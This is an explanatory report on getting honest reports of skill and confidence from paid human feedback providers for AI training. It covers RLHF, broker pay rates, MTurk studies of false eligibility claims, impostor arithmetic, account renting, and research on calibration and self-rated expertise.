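# Getting Honest Reports of Skill and Confidence from People Who Give AI Training Feedback

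## Why developers ask feedback providers how much they know

Developers of large language models hire people to compare, grade and correct a model's answers or write better ones, then train the model partly on these judgments. Much of this work now calls for knowledge that the developer's staff lack, such as whether a drug dose is safe or whether a contract clause would hold up in court. The developer has to decide how far to trust each person's judgment, and the easiest way to find out is to ask them how much they know. But pay, further work and influence over the model all give people reasons to overstate their knowledge.

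A *feedback provider* is a person paid to give feedback for training AI, and a *self-assessment* is any report a provider makes about their own competence. Economists, statisticians and psychologists studied how to get honest reports of this kind long before language models existed.

### How human feedback trains a model

A model first learns to predict text from a very large body of writing, and at that stage it reproduces whatever the writing contains, falsehoods and abuse included. The main technique for correcting this is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, breaks it into four steps:

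1. People rank several of the model's outputs by some criterion, such as harmfulness.
2. If more than one person ranked the same outputs, the developer combines their rankings, for instance by majority.
3. The developer uses the rankings to train a *reward model*, a second model that can score any output.
4. The developer fine-tunes the original model so that it produces outputs with higher scores.

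The simplest ranking is a *preference comparison*, a judgment of which of two responses is better. The reward model scores each response, and the gap between the scores predicts how likely a person is to prefer one over the other. Over many thousands of pairs, training raises the score of the chosen response and lowers the score of the rejected one until the predictions fit the recorded choices. The reward model can then score responses that no person has read, generalizing from mistaken choices as readily as from sound ones. Some newer methods, such as direct preference optimization, skip the reward model and train on the comparisons directly, but they depend just as much on the quality of the choices.

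Suppose a developer collects 100 comparisons about medicines. Pharmacists made 60 of them and are right 95 percent of the time. People who were guessing made the other 40 and are right half the time. The developer gets 57 + 20 = 77 correct choices but can't tell from the data which choices were guesses. With that information, the developer could drop the guesses and train on the remaining 60 comparisons, 57 of them correct.

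Providers also give feedback in other forms. *Ethics and Persuasion in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lodoen and Orchard, 2025) lists yes-or-no verdicts and free-form comments alongside rankings. The most expensive work now involves writing. The journalist Josh Dzieza spoke to more than 30 workers for a feature in The Verge and New York Magazine, published in Chinese by 凤凰网 as *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026). Some of them write *rubrics*, detailed lists of what a good answer to a given request must contain. Others write the ideal answer, explain every step that led to it, or invent requests that make the model fail.

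Developers need rubrics because computers can't automatically check some kinds of work. A coding model can improve by trial and error because a computer can test whether a program runs. No such test exists for a financial analysis or a piece of advertising copy, so AI companies have, by Dzieza's account, spent billions of dollars on having professionals write rubrics. Misplaced trust does more harm here than when people compare answers, because a bad criterion affects the grade of every answer the developer checks against it, while a bad comparison spoils only one data point.

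### Who does the work, and what it pays

Developers mostly hire through brokers. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) names Mercor, Surge, Outlier, DataAnnotation and Micro1 among the firms that supply lawyers, bankers, programmers and journalists to companies such as OpenAI and Meta, at rates that can exceed $150 an hour. In *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy*, Mercor's co-founder, Foody (2026), put the company's network at more than five million experts and announced a funding round that valued the company at $20 billion. Riley's *Mercor raises $750M at $20B valuation to take AI agent evaluation* (2026) reports that most of Mercor's work so far has been for the leading AI labs and that its annualized revenue passed $2 billion in June. Contractors keep 60 to 70 percent of what Mercor bills, according to The Next Web's *A 23-year-old's AI startup wants a $20bn valuation*.

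Far fewer people are working at any one time. Mercor pays 30,000 contractors more than $4 million a day, or a little over $130 each, according to The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026). Those contractors are less than 1% of a network of five million, so getting onto a project at all is valuable, apart from the hourly rate.

Advertised rates vary with the field that an applicant claims. On December 5, 2026, a job board that tracks these platforms counted 4,968 open roles with a median advertised rate of $50 an hour, in AITraining.jobs' *AI Training Jobs & Remote AI Trainer Jobs*. For coding the median was $60, according to AITraining.jobs' *AI Training Coding Jobs*. The same board compares platforms within each field in AITraining.jobs' *The AI Training Rate Card*, which gave these medians for December 4:

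| Field | Highest-paying platform | Lowest-paying platform | Platforms compared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine and nursing | $180 (Handshake AI) | $37 (Invisible) | 15 |
| Finance and accounting | $180 (Surge AI) | $18 (Volga Partners) | 17 |
| Law | $141 (IXO) | $20 (RWS TrainAI Community) | 11 |
| Software and IT | $110 (IXO) | $30 (Rise Data Labs) | 18 |

These are advertised rates, which may differ from actual earnings, and they vary partly because platforms hire in different countries. In the table, a claim to know medicine or law can be worth well over $100 an hour on one platform and almost nothing on another, so the temptation to make the claim falsely will vary too.

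Brokers sell credentials as well as labor. Scale AI's *The human experts behind frontier AI* advertises "millions of experts" in more than 370 fields, including alumni of every Ivy League university and staff from over 60 percent of the Fortune 500. It lists ranking model responses among its finance experts' tasks. Scale calls its experts verified, but a broker that earns more from an impressive roster has mixed motives about checking it, and a developer that buys from a broker relies on the broker's honesty as well as the provider's.

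### Confidence, skill and credentials

"How much do you know?" can mean several things, and a developer needs different answers for different decisions.

A *confidence report* is a provider's stated probability that a particular answer they gave is right. For example, a provider might choose response A over response B and say they are 70 percent sure. Developers can give a choice made at 95 percent confidence more weight in training than one made at 55 percent, or send the doubtful item to a second person.

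Skill at a kind of task is broader, and it matters mainly for deciding who should get the tax questions and who should get the poetry. OpenAI asked about it when hiring people to train InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. Coyne notes that applicants had to assess their own ability to recognize sensitive speech for different groups of people.

A credential, meaning a degree, a license or a job history, usually determines who is hired and often the rate of pay. Lodoen and Orchard report that developers commonly screen for a minimum level of education and, for translation work, prefer people proficient in both languages.

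Credentials, skill at judging answers, and confidence in a particular answer are easily confused, but a person can have one without the others. A cardiologist has a medical credential but may be poor at judging whether a patient would understand an explanation, and may be unsure about the question on the screen if it concerns kidneys. The three also differ in how easily an outsider can verify them. A university can confirm a degree, but assessing skill requires checking a run of answers, and nobody else can observe how sure a person felt when giving an answer. A report of that confidence would help most with a single training example, but it is also the hardest to verify.

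### Why asking is not enough

Economists call this a problem of *private information*, in which one party to a deal knows something that matters to the other but that the other cannot see. The provider knows, at least roughly, whether they understood the question, while the developer sees only the answer. Checking every answer would solve the problem, but a developer that could do so cheaply would have little need for the provider.

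Suppose a project pays generalists $20 an hour and pays $60 an hour to anyone who ticks a box marked "specialist", and nobody checks. Of 100 applicants, 30 are specialists. Ticking the box raises anyone's pay by $40 an hour, so if everyone cares only about money, all 100 tick it. The developer learns nothing, because 30 percent of the self-declared specialists are real, the same share as in the whole pool. An hour of everyone's work costs $6,000, compared with $3,200 if everyone had answered truthfully. Each hour of real specialist work costs the developer $200.

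Some people tell the truth even when lying pays more. If 20 of the 70 generalists do, then 80 people tick the box and 37.5 percent of them are specialists, so the answers are slightly informative. But those 20 earn a third of what the generalists who lie get for the same work.

Suppose the developer adds a test that catches a false specialist with probability *q*, that anyone caught earns nothing, and that real specialists always pass. A generalist who ticks the box then expects 60 × (1 − *q*) dollars an hour, compared with a certain $20 for telling the truth. Lying has the lower expected pay once *q* exceeds two thirds. If the specialist rate were $30 instead of $60, a test that caught one false claim in three would remove the gain. A developer can therefore strengthen the test or narrow the pay gap, though narrowing it too far will drive away real specialists who can earn more elsewhere.

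A payment rule is *incentive compatible* if a provider expects to earn most by reporting truthfully. A box where providers report their own skill meets that standard only if their answers are checked with a good enough test. One common test is the *gold question*, an item whose answer the developer already knows, mixed in with the ordinary work so that providers cannot tell which is which. Gold questions also let developers pay for stated probabilities using formulas called proper scoring rules, under which honesty earns the most on average.

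### Lies and honest mistakes

The generalist in the example made a *strategic misreport*, a self-assessment that the provider knows is false but gives because it benefits them. An *honest error* is a self-assessment that the provider believes but that does not match their performance. It can be an overestimate or an underestimate, so a modest specialist who leaves the box blank has also made an honest error.

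Deliberate exaggeration and sincere overconfidence can look identical in the data, but payment affects them differently. A generalist may sincerely believe that two years of reading medical blogs has made her an expert. Raising *q* from one half to nine tenths does nothing to deter her, because she expects to pass the test. An incentive-compatible rule gets her to report her mistaken belief truthfully, but doesn't correct it.

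Payment can still help somewhat when a provider is honestly mistaken about her own skill. If her earnings depend on judging herself accurately, she has a reason to think harder before she answers. If the developer tells her how she scored, she may revise her opinion or leave for work that pays better. But these effects depend on her noticing and learning, whereas payment affects a liar immediately, because the liar already knows the truth and only needs a reason to tell it.

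The usual measure of honest error in confidence reports is *calibration*, the match between stated confidence and the share of answers that are right. If a provider says "80 percent sure" on 50 questions, about 40 of those answers should be correct. If only 30 are, the provider is overconfident at that level. Calibration is separate from skill. Someone who is right 55 percent of the time on two-way choices and always says "55 percent" is perfectly calibrated but barely better than chance. That person's reports are still useful, because the developer learns from them to look elsewhere for reliable answers.

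### When there may be no right answer

Reporting confidence in an answer makes sense only if the answer can be right. Researchers disagree about how often the judgments used in training can be right, because they disagree about what those judgments are for.

Coyne separates three views. Under the *evidence* view, a provider's judgment is evidence about something independent of it, either a plain fact, such as whether a model gave the correct dose of a medicine, or a fact about other people, such as whether a community finds a song lyric offensive. Under the *authority* view, providers have some standing to settle a question themselves, much as members of a representative assembly do, and their judgments count because of who they are. Under the *extension* view, providers apply the developer's own preferences to the many cases the developer has no time to judge.

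Competence means something different under each view. For the dosage question, it is medical knowledge, and confidence, skill and credentials are all relevant. For the lyric, a developer could look for people who are unusually good at reading their community, or could poll a representative sample, in which case nobody needs a qualification. Where providers extend the developer's preferences, competence is the ability to predict the developer, and an excellent doctor who disagrees with company policy makes a poor provider. Under the authority view, expertise mostly doesn't matter. The judgments carry weight because the providers are representative, and screening for expertise would make them less so. Weighting votes by self-declared expertise would also give more influence to anyone who claimed expertise to make the model take their side.

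Real projects mix these views. The InstructGPT researchers wrote that they were aligning the model to their own preferences, and one of their hiring criteria counted against applicants who agreed with them less than 75 percent of the time. Yet they also asked applicants to rate their own ability to spot sensitive speech, which makes more sense if the applicants know something the researchers don't. Coyne treats this as a minor inconsistency. That may be too harsh, since Coyne also allows that a developer may prefer to track an outside standard, which makes it reasonable to ask who is good at tracking it. Coyne takes testing against the developer's gold answers as another sign of the extension view. That fits questions of tone or policy, but a gold question whose answer comes from a pharmacology reference tests knowledge of pharmacology.

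Coyne advises splitting the judgment into parts, each with its own instructions, providers and checks, instead of collecting a single overall verdict. For example, a provider who reviews a chatbot's reply about a medicine could give a probability that the dose is correct, which the developer can score against a reference. The provider could separately say which tone they prefer, without giving a probability.

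## How and why feedback providers misstate their expertise

People who want paid work often claim to qualify for it when they don't. The best measurements of this come from Amazon Mechanical Turk (MTurk), an online marketplace where researchers and companies post small paid tasks, such as surveys. Many of these surveys are meant only for certain people, such as smokers over 50, and researchers rely on workers to say whether they fit. A developer that finds chemists by asking applicants whether they are chemists relies on self-reports in much the same way.

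### Experiments on false eligibility claims

Wessling, Huber and Netzer (2017), in *MTurk Character Misrepresentation*, asked workers about themselves before the answers had any effect on pay, so that they would have truthful answers against which to detect later lies. Their panel of 1,108 American workers filled in up to eight surveys covering their backgrounds, personalities, pets and possessions.

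The researchers then posted new paid studies that only panelists could see. Most of the notices stated who could take part, and anyone who claimed to meet the requirement was admitted and paid. The researchers counted people as impostors if they claimed to qualify but had answered differently in the earlier survey. Because answers can also change when people misclick or their circumstances change, such as when they buy a kayak, most of the studies had a control version that asked the same question but let everyone in.

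| Entry requirement | Panelists who met it | Paid respondents who changed their answer to qualify | Respondents who changed their answer in the control | Ineligible panelists' rate of entry, relative to eligible panelists' |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Owns a dog or a cat | 70% | 24% | no control | 74% |
| Owns a dog and a cat | 19% | 71% | no control | 57% |
| Owns a kayak | 7% | 83% | 4% | 37% |
| Aged 50 or over | 13% | 43% | 0% | 11% |
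| Raised Catholic | 30% | 39% | 4% | 27% |
| Female | 49% | 25% | 0% | 32% |

Across the studies, 24 to 83 percent of paid participants had changed their answer to get in, compared with 0 to 4 percent in the controls. The study of women gives the cleanest comparison, because the researchers randomly assigned panelists to a version with or without the requirement. With the requirement, 25 percent of 141 respondents had changed the sex they reported, compared with none of the 154 without it. Workers changed their answers even though a consent form warned them that researchers could link their answers across studies.

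The table's last column is calculated from the two percentage columns after the requirement. Of every 100 people in the kayak study, 83 came from the 93 percent of panelists without a kayak and 17 from the 7 percent with one. Panelists without a kayak therefore entered at 37 percent of the rate of kayak owners, or (83 ÷ 93) ÷ (17 ÷ 7). Wessling and colleagues report only 83 ÷ 93, or 89 percent, and describe it as the rate of deceit among people in a position to deceive. That overstates how many people lied, because when a trait is rare, this ratio is close to 100 percent even if most ineligible people stay honest or stay away.

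The paper also suggests that people lie more readily about possessions, which are hard to disprove, than about stable traits such as age. The per-head figures support this, though less strongly than the published ones. They range from 37 to 74 percent for possessions and from 11 to 32 percent for age, religious upbringing and sex, so the lowest possession figure, for kayaks, is close to the highest trait figure, for sex. If the pattern carries over to AI training, false claims of being "good at judging medical answers" should be more common than false claims of holding a medical license, which a developer can look up.

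People seem to give up quickly when asked for proof. One of the researchers had earlier sought workers who had written more than ten reviews on Yelp, a site for rating local businesses. Almost 900 people started the study, and all but 33 dropped out when asked for a screenshot of their reviews. Some of those who left may have been real reviewers who didn't want the bother.

Impostors were hard to spot by any other means. In the study of women, the 35 men who had claimed to be women had an average approval rating of 99.2 percent from past employers, compared with 99.1 percent for the women. The men spent about as long on the survey, and none failed the attention check, a question that catches people who aren't reading. With only 35 impostors, the study could have missed a small difference, but a developer can't assume that people who work carefully applied honestly.

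The impostors' answers did differ from the real women's. When respondents chose between phone cases, the impostors liked pink much more than the real women did, while men who took the survey without pretending to be women strongly disliked it. The impostors seem to have answered as they imagined a woman would. Someone pretending to be a pharmacist who compares two answers about a medicine might likewise pick the one that sounds more like a pharmacist, which would train the reward model to prefer jargon.

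*Lie for a Dime* (Chandler and Paolacci, 2017) reports four studies on MTurk in which a substantial number of workers misrepresented their demographics or possessions to qualify. Some saw the requirement stated in the study, while others worked it out after a study turned them away or from experience with similar studies. Leaving the requirement out of the job notice therefore offers limited protection if applicants can try again or guess that an AI company pays more for doctors. Wessling and colleagues recommend asking about traits in a separate, earlier survey, when workers have no reason to lie.

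### Why rare skills suffer most

The full title of Chandler and Paolacci's paper says that most screening answers are honest while most participants are impostors. Both can be true when the trait being screened for is rare.

Suppose 1,000 people apply for a project that needs tax lawyers, and 50 of them are tax lawyers. All 50 say they are, and 20 percent of the other 950, or 190 people, falsely claim to be. Although 810 of the 1,000 applicants answer honestly, about 79 percent of the 240 who pass the screen are impostors.

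In general, if a share *p* of applicants have the skill and a share *l* of the rest claim it falsely, the share of impostors among those who pass is

(1 − *p*) × *l* ÷ [*p* + (1 − *p*) × *l*].

Keeping *l* at 20 percent and changing only how rare the skill is gives the following:

| Applicants who have the skill | Impostors among those who pass |
|---|---|
| 50% | 17% |
| 20% | 44% |
| 5% | 79% |
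| 1% | 95% |

If a share *p* of applicants have a skill and a share *l* of the rest falsely claim it, impostors outnumber experts whenever *l* is greater than *p* ÷ (1 − *p*). For a skill that 5 percent of applicants have, that means about one in every 19 unqualified people lying. Wessling and colleagues found the same pattern in their pet studies. The share of impostors rose from 24 to 71 percent when participants had to own both pets instead of either one, although ineligible panelists were no more likely to enter.

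False claims of expertise also make the training data less accurate. If the 50 tax lawyers judge 95 percent of comparisons correctly and the 190 impostors guess, about 59 percent of the "expert" comparisons will be correct. To bring impostors below 10 percent of those who pass, the developer would need a test that rejects about 97 percent of impostors and passes every real tax lawyer.

In the formula, *p* is the share of applicants who have the expertise, which a developer rarely knows. An advertisement in a bar association's newsletter will draw mostly lawyers, but one that promises $141 an hour on a public job board will draw more people who aren't lawyers. That lowers *p*, while the high pay increases the reward for lying.

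### How many people lie

The value of *l* is much less certain than the arithmetic. Some researchers have asked participants directly. Kay (2025), in *Why you shouldn't trust data collected on MTurk*, cites a 2024 study by Stagnaro and colleagues in which about 40 percent of MTurk participants said they lie when they answer surveys there. In Kay's earlier work, about a third said their responses might not be entirely accurate.

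These admissions are hard to interpret, because many MTurk respondents don't seem to read the questions. Kay gave people 27 pairs of contradictory statements, such as "I talk a lot" and "I rarely talk". On Connect and Prolific, two other survey platforms, people who agreed with one statement usually disagreed with the other. On MTurk, for more than 96 percent of the pairs, people who agreed with one statement tended to agree with the other too. Someone who agrees with every statement will also agree with a statement that they lie. Kay found that neither standard attention checks nor hiring only workers with good records solved the problem.

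Questions about invented traits also can't distinguish liars from people who tick boxes without reading, although a developer would want to avoid both. In *Effects of Excluding Those Who Report Having "Syndomitis" or "Chekalism"*, 1,708 of 6,832 MTurk respondents (25 percent) said they had a health condition that the researchers had made up, and all of the respondents had good approval records.

Some estimates are lower. A trial protocol, *Mindfulness-Based App to Reduce Stress in Caregivers of Persons With Alzheimer Disease*, cites a study by Hydock in which just over 12 percent of MTurk participants falsified their identity for a chance at money. If 5 percent of applicants had a required skill and 12 percent of the rest falsely claimed it, impostors would still make up about 70 percent of those who passed the screening.

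Low pay doesn't keep people honest either. *Assessing Diabetes-Relevant Data Provided by Undergraduate and Crowdsourced Web-Based Survey Participants* describes a 25-minute survey that paid 25 cents. The researchers assumed nobody would fake diabetes for so little, but nearly a third of the responses came from duplicate internet addresses, often seconds apart. They concluded that workers were probably retrying the qualification page until they got through.

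None of these figures applies directly to AI training. Brokers interview many applicants and check their identity documents, which MTurk surveys don't do, and a professional with a public reputation has more to lose than an anonymous survey worker. But someone who falsely claims a well-paid specialty can earn a dollar or two every minute, which is all that a false claim on MTurk pays in total.

### Cases from AI training

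Journalists have documented several kinds of misrepresentation in AI training, though none of the cases measures how common false expertise is.

In 2025 Sam Blum reported on leaked Scale AI documents in the business magazine Inc. (Techmeme, *Internal docs*). The documents concerned "Bulba Experts", a program meant to have experts in various fields train Google's AI. Landymore, summarizing the report in *The AI Company Zuckerberg Just Poured $14 Billion Into*, writes that contributors flooded the program with gibberish, false information and chatbot text between March 2023 and April 2024. A former contributor told Inc. that the work often called for advanced degrees that many contributors lacked. A former manager who reviewed their work said that clients required certain degrees but that nobody checked. Scale AI called the story inaccurate and said its safeguards removed spam before anything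 reached customers.

If the former workers are right, a client can pay for experts and get people whom nobody screened. But Landymore doesn't say how many contributors lacked the required degree, or whether they had claimed to have it. If contributors joined a project without being asked about a degree, it was the broker who misstated their expertise to the client.

Identity checks can also fail to show who is doing the work. AlgorithmWatch's *Scams and Shadow Workers* reports on an undercover investigation of people who trade accounts on Outlier, a platform owned by Scale AI. Outlier pays local rates, so a worker in Kenya or India can earn much more through a European or American account. Buyers hide their location with a residential proxy, a service that routes their internet traffic through a home in the account's country. Instead of selling their accounts, some owners hire a "tasker"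 to do the work and split the pay. One tasker, who offered to do maths, chemistry and biology, said he kept 50 percent of what he earned on a Canadian account.

Business Insider's *AI training is booming* reports that at least 100 Facebook groups offered real or fake AI training accounts, and that about 40 of the groups were removed for breaking the site's rules. The reporters paid $100 for an account advertised as paying $35 an hour, but the seller demanded another $50 and never handed it over. They also let a man with a Kenyan phone number start opening an account in the name of a Spanish resident, and stopped when Outlier asked for photo identification. The reporting shows that many accounts are on offer and that some of the offers are fraudulent, but it doesn't show how many accounts strangers control.

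Someone who rents an account misstates their identity and location but may still be good at the work. One of the taskers who responded to AlgorithmWatch specialized in mathematical problems. However, the developer cannot judge the renter's skill from any degree, test score or record of past accuracy on the account, because these belong to the account holder.

Outlier told the reporters that every contributor must pass identity verification and that it monitors behavior for signs of fraud. *The people training AI say they're being surveilled* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that the privacy group noyb filed five complaints in Europe on October 27, 2026 over Outlier's identity checks and tracking of workers. Scale AI rejected the allegations the next day, saying that it discloses its practices and that contributors agree to them.

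Contractors may also pass off a model's judgment as their own. For *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, Cox (2026) spoke to three contractors on OpenAI projects, which can include more than ten thousand people. One said that "tons" had been caught using AI. Another admitted using it and shared what they presented as their termination letter, which cited problems with the "authenticity" of their work. Mercor, which employed two of the three, said its contracts prohibit this and that it immediately removes anyone it confirms has done it.

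A contractor who submits a chatbot's work may be a real expert, so verifying their degree wouldn't have prevented it. Any confidence they report would describe the chatbot's answer instead of their own knowledge, and chatbots can also pass skill tests. According to Cox, OpenAI's contractors are told not to use AI-detection software, because it is unreliable, and to look for patterns such as repetitive wording and very fast work. Reviewers who judge by such signs will miss careful cheats and may accuse honest people who write quickly, so the number of dismissals is a poor guide to the number of offenders.

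### Why providers overstate what they know

Places on projects are scarce, and many applicants have few alternatives. Bianet describes a workforce that includes laid-off professionals, underemployed writers and new graduates with advanced degrees in a brutal job market. Arends and Cleary, investigating the platform Mindrift for Africa Uncensored in 2025, found workers who went weeks or months without tasks. When Mindrift celebrated its 10,000th member, a South African worker told them there was "definitely not enough work for 10,000 people". A worker in that position who admits not knowing a subject may earn nothing that month.

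Higher pay gives people who already have work a reason to claim a better-paid field or country. Even tiny sums can have some effect on what people report. *Frustration and ennui among Amazon MTurk workers* describes an experiment by Suri and colleagues in which workers reported rolls of virtual dice and earned slightly more for some numbers than for others. The reported rolls differed from what chance would produce.

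Once people are hired, fear of removal probably distorts their confidence reports more than their claims about credentials. A provider may worry that saying "55 percent sure" too often will look incompetent, and always say "90 percent" to look like the expert the developer wanted. Workers have reason to worry, because platforms can drop them without explanation. A Nigerian worker told Arends and Cleary that Mindrift blocked her account, with about $140 still in it, for breaking a rule it never named. Fear can also lead to more deception. According to *The Secret Life of Data Labelers*, some workers keep several accounts in case they lose one for breaking the rules.

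People also want to think well of themselves, which can lead them to overstate their expertise or to report it honestly. A lawyer may claim to know tax law because admitting otherwise is embarrassing, or may sincerely believe it. But many people see themselves as honest and will give up money to stay that way. Wessling and colleagues found some evidence of this when they asked 736 workers to guess the number of gumballs in a jar, with a $1 bonus for a correct guess, and told each worker the answer afterward. Someone soon posted the answer on a workers' forum. Other members criticized the post, a moderator removed it within minutes, and only 3.8 percent of the workers got the bonus.

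### How brokers and developers make it worse

Unpaid screening gives applicants a stronger reason to overstate their expertise. Contractors for Scale AI complained of long unpaid onboarding sessions and less work, according to Business Insider's *Pay cuts, poaching, and pivoting*. The Nigerian worker at Mindrift spent nearly three months on tests and waited another month for her first task. Suppose an application takes three unpaid hours and an honest generalist is accepted one time in ten. The generalist would work an average of 30 unpaid hours to get a place. If a false claim of expertise raises the chance of acceptance to one in three, the average falls to nine hours. Honest experts also have to do this unpaid work, and those with other offers are the most likely to give up.

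Brokers' interest in an impressive roster also affects how they advertise and recruit. Surge AI advertises Supreme Court litigators, McKinsey principals and platinum recording artists, according to a magazine feature excerpted by beSpacific. Mindrift tells potential clients that if they need 50 cybersecurity experts, it has already found and vetted them. Arends and Cleary counted more than 5,770 Mindrift job postings in about four months, with only 238 different titles. Researchers they interviewed argued that brokers build large pools of workers to impress clients and investors. Mindrift says it needs a large pool because most contributors work only a few hours a week, and both explanations may be true.

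The people who commission the work often test skill badly. Rothschild, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *The Problems with Proxies*, drew on interviews with 52 people who had hired workers through platforms such as MTurk for AI projects. Many of those interviewed had naive ideas about who the workers were and what they could do, and relied on improvised qualification tasks to choose them. The researchers argue that these tasks often don't measure what they are supposed to, or don't do so consistently.

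A bad test lets impostors through and also turns away experts. The 1,000 applicants for the tax project include 50 real tax lawyers and 190 impostors. If a test passes all the lawyers but screens out only two thirds of the impostors, about 63 impostors remain, and they make up 56 percent of those who pass. If the test also wrongly fails a third of the lawyers, only about 33 lawyers remain and the impostors' share rises to 66 percent.

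## What self-assessments predict, and how to ask for them

Getting people to assess themselves honestly is worth the effort only if their honest assessments are useful. Researchers have tested this by asking people to estimate their scores or rate their confidence, then checking how well they did.

### How well workers estimate their own scores

In *It's Getting Crowded! Improving the Effectiveness of Microtask Crowdsourcing*, Gadiraju (2017) asked 2,000 workers on the CrowdFlower platform to answer 15 logic questions each. The questions had eight difficulty levels, from American school grade 5 to grade 12, with 250 workers at each level. All workers earned $7.50 an hour, so claiming a high score brought no extra pay. Gadiraju excluded the workers who failed an attention check, about 13 percent of the total.

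After the test, workers estimated how many questions they had answered correctly, how many other workers would get right on average, and where they would rank among everyone, from 1 to 100. Averaged across the eight grade levels, the lowest-scoring quarter overestimated their rank by about 30 percentile points, while the highest-scoring quarter underestimated theirs by about 4. The average score fell from 78 percent at grade 5 to 29 percent at grade 12, and on the harder tests even the best workers overestimated themselves.

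The psychologists Justin Kruger and David Dunning reported a similar pattern among university students in 1999. They argued that people need the same knowledge to solve a problem as to tell whether they have solved it. Critics reply that part of the pattern is a statistical artifact. If everyone estimated 8 out of 15 regardless of ability, a worker who scored 4 would overestimate by 4 and one who scored 12 would underestimate by 4, even though their self-knowledge was equal. Gadiraju leaves that dispute aside, and a developer can too, because the weakest workers' estimates are too high under either explanation.

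Letting workers see how others answered didn't reliably fix the problem. Gadiraju invited the top and bottom quarters of workers back to repeat the test, with a chart beside each question showing everyone's earlier answers. The bottom quarter were still usually worse at estimating their scores, though at two of the eight levels the top quarter were worse.

### Selecting people who know how well they did

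Even inaccurate estimates can be useful, because a developer can compare them with the real scores and prefer people whose estimates are close. Gadiraju tried this on two ordinary crowdsourcing jobs.

In the first, 300 workers labeled five tweets as positive, negative or neutral, then estimated how many they had labeled correctly. A conventional screen would admit anyone who got at least four right, which 110 workers did. Gadiraju also required their estimates to be within one of their actual scores, which left 70. Fifty of those workers came back during the following week and labeled 30 new tweets with nearly 94 percent accuracy. Another 50 workers who had passed only the conventional screen averaged about 78 percent, although the two groups had done almost equally well on the five test tweets.

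The extra question may not explain the whole gap. The first group had to return later for a job that paid five cents, while the second group went straight on to it, so the people who returned may have been unusually diligent. Gadiraju acknowledges this possibility but considers the gap too large for it to undermine the result.

The second job didn't have that problem, because all 100 workers continued without a break. They checked used-car advertisements for damage or mileage that didn't match the pictures. After nine questions, 64 workers had at least 70 percent right, and they averaged 84 percent on the rest of the job. Of those 64, the 49 who had also estimated their scores to within one correct answer averaged 89.6 percent. If both averages are correct, the 15 workers the extra rule removed averaged only about 66 percent.

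In the tweet study, the rule couldn't have removed anyone for overconfidence. Everyone who passed the first screen had scored 4 or 5 out of 5, so nobody could overestimate by more than one, which the rule allowed. The 40 people it removed must have estimated at least two too low. Some may have guessed and been lucky, in which case their low estimates were honest and helpful. Others may have been good but modest.

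The rule is also easy to beat. In the tweet study, a worker who always answers "4" will be within one point of any passing score, and "8" works the same way for the nine questions about cars. Gadiraju advises telling workers that the accuracy of their estimates counts, because they might otherwise exaggerate to get in. But a developer who reveals the exact rule should expect many workers to give the safe answer regardless of how they think they did.

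Even when nobody games it, the extra rule excludes many otherwise qualified workers, with 36 percent rejected in the tweet study and 23 percent in the car study. A developer can easily replace people who label tweets, but may not be able to do without a quarter of its tax lawyers.

### Confidence in an answer and knowledge of a topic

Asking how sure someone is of one answer can give a very different result from asking how much they know about the subject. In *Effects of objective and subjective competence*, Samimi, Ravana and colleagues had crowd workers judge whether documents were relevant to a search topic, and compared their judgments with experts' judgments. After each judgment, workers rated their knowledge of the topic, the difficulty of the judgment and their confidence in it, each from 1 (lowest) to 4 (highest). Half the documents were relevant, so guessing would be right about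 half the time. The table shows how often workers agreed with the experts across 1,276 judgments.

| Rating | Confidence in the judgment | Difficulty of the judgment | Knowledge of the topic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47% | 80% | 66% |
| 2 | 60% | 69% | 75% |
| 3 | 69% | 63% | 71% |
| 4 | 73% | 57% | 60% |

Accuracy rose steadily with confidence and fell steadily with difficulty. Self-rated knowledge did not predict higher accuracy, and the workers who claimed the most knowledge were the least accurate. They may have overestimated themselves. Samimi and colleagues also suggest that they may really have known more and held stronger opinions, which led them to disagree with the assessors. In that case, some of the best judgments would be scored as mistakes against the answer key.

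The difficulty question was more useful than the confidence question for finding correct judgments. Workers chose one of the top two confidence levels for 83 percent of their judgments, and those two levels differed in accuracy by only 4 percentage points. They called 27 percent of the judgments "easy", and 80 percent of those were right. People may find it less embarrassing to call a question hard than to say they are unsure of their answer.

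A ten-question vocabulary test also predicted accuracy better than self-rated knowledge did. Workers with nine or ten correct answers agreed with the experts 76 percent of the time, compared with 62 percent for those with four to eight.

Self-ratings seem to work better when the topic is narrow. In *Effects of Expertise Assessment on the Quality of Task Routing*, ul Hassan, O'Riain and Curry asked volunteers to rate their knowledge from "none" to "excellent", then sent each factual question to the person with the highest rating on its topic. One group rated their knowledge of film genres and another rated their knowledge of named actors. The ratings for actors led to significantly more correct answers. Someone can know action films well and still be unable to answer a question about a particular one, while knowing Tom Hanks's life is much closer to knowing the answer to a question about him.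 The groups had only 11 and 26 members, so differences between the people may explain part of the result.

Self-ratings were most useful for deciding what to test. Skipping questions on topics people said they didn't know cut assessment work by 20 to 50 percent and kept accuracy on later questions within 5 percent of that achieved with full testing. For film genres, however, testing people only on topics where they rated themselves "excellent" worked worse than using the self-ratings alone.

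Broad labels are still a problem in recent work. Hartmann (2026), in *Who is the Pronoun Pro?*, asked people whether "they" in Reddit comments meant a group, an unspecified person or a specific one. Native speakers on Prolific were right 68.5 percent of the time if they had listed "English language" among their skills and 69.0 percent if they hadn't. Hartmann had assumed the label meant linguistics, but workers probably didn't read it that way. Seven students chosen for their results in linguistics classes averaged 80.8 percent, even though English was their second language. With so few students, their lead could be due to chance.

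### Confidence ratings in AI feedback data

Several recent AI datasets record how sure raters were, which lets researchers test whether stated confidence is informative. In *PADMÉ* (Chang, Mao and Qi, 2026), six people compared pairs of conversations between users and AI agents and said which was better by a criterion such as friendliness. Three people judged each pair, and each marked their choice as a guess, a leaning or certain. Agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance), was 0.545 for pairs where all three raters were certain and 0.270 for the rest. Certainty therefore predicted agreement, though raters who were certain still disagreed fairly often.

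Other projects ask how much better one response is. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), people compared two answers to their own past ChatGPT requests on a scale from "A much better" to "B much better". Ten of them judged the same pairs again three days later. They picked the same side in 34 of 46 cases (74 percent) where they had first said "much better", and in 17 of 29 (59 percent) where they had said "slightly better". With so few repeats, the gap could easily be chance. The researchers used only the strong preferences to test their reward model. Strength of preference also isn't the same as confidence, because a person can be certain that one answer is slightly better.

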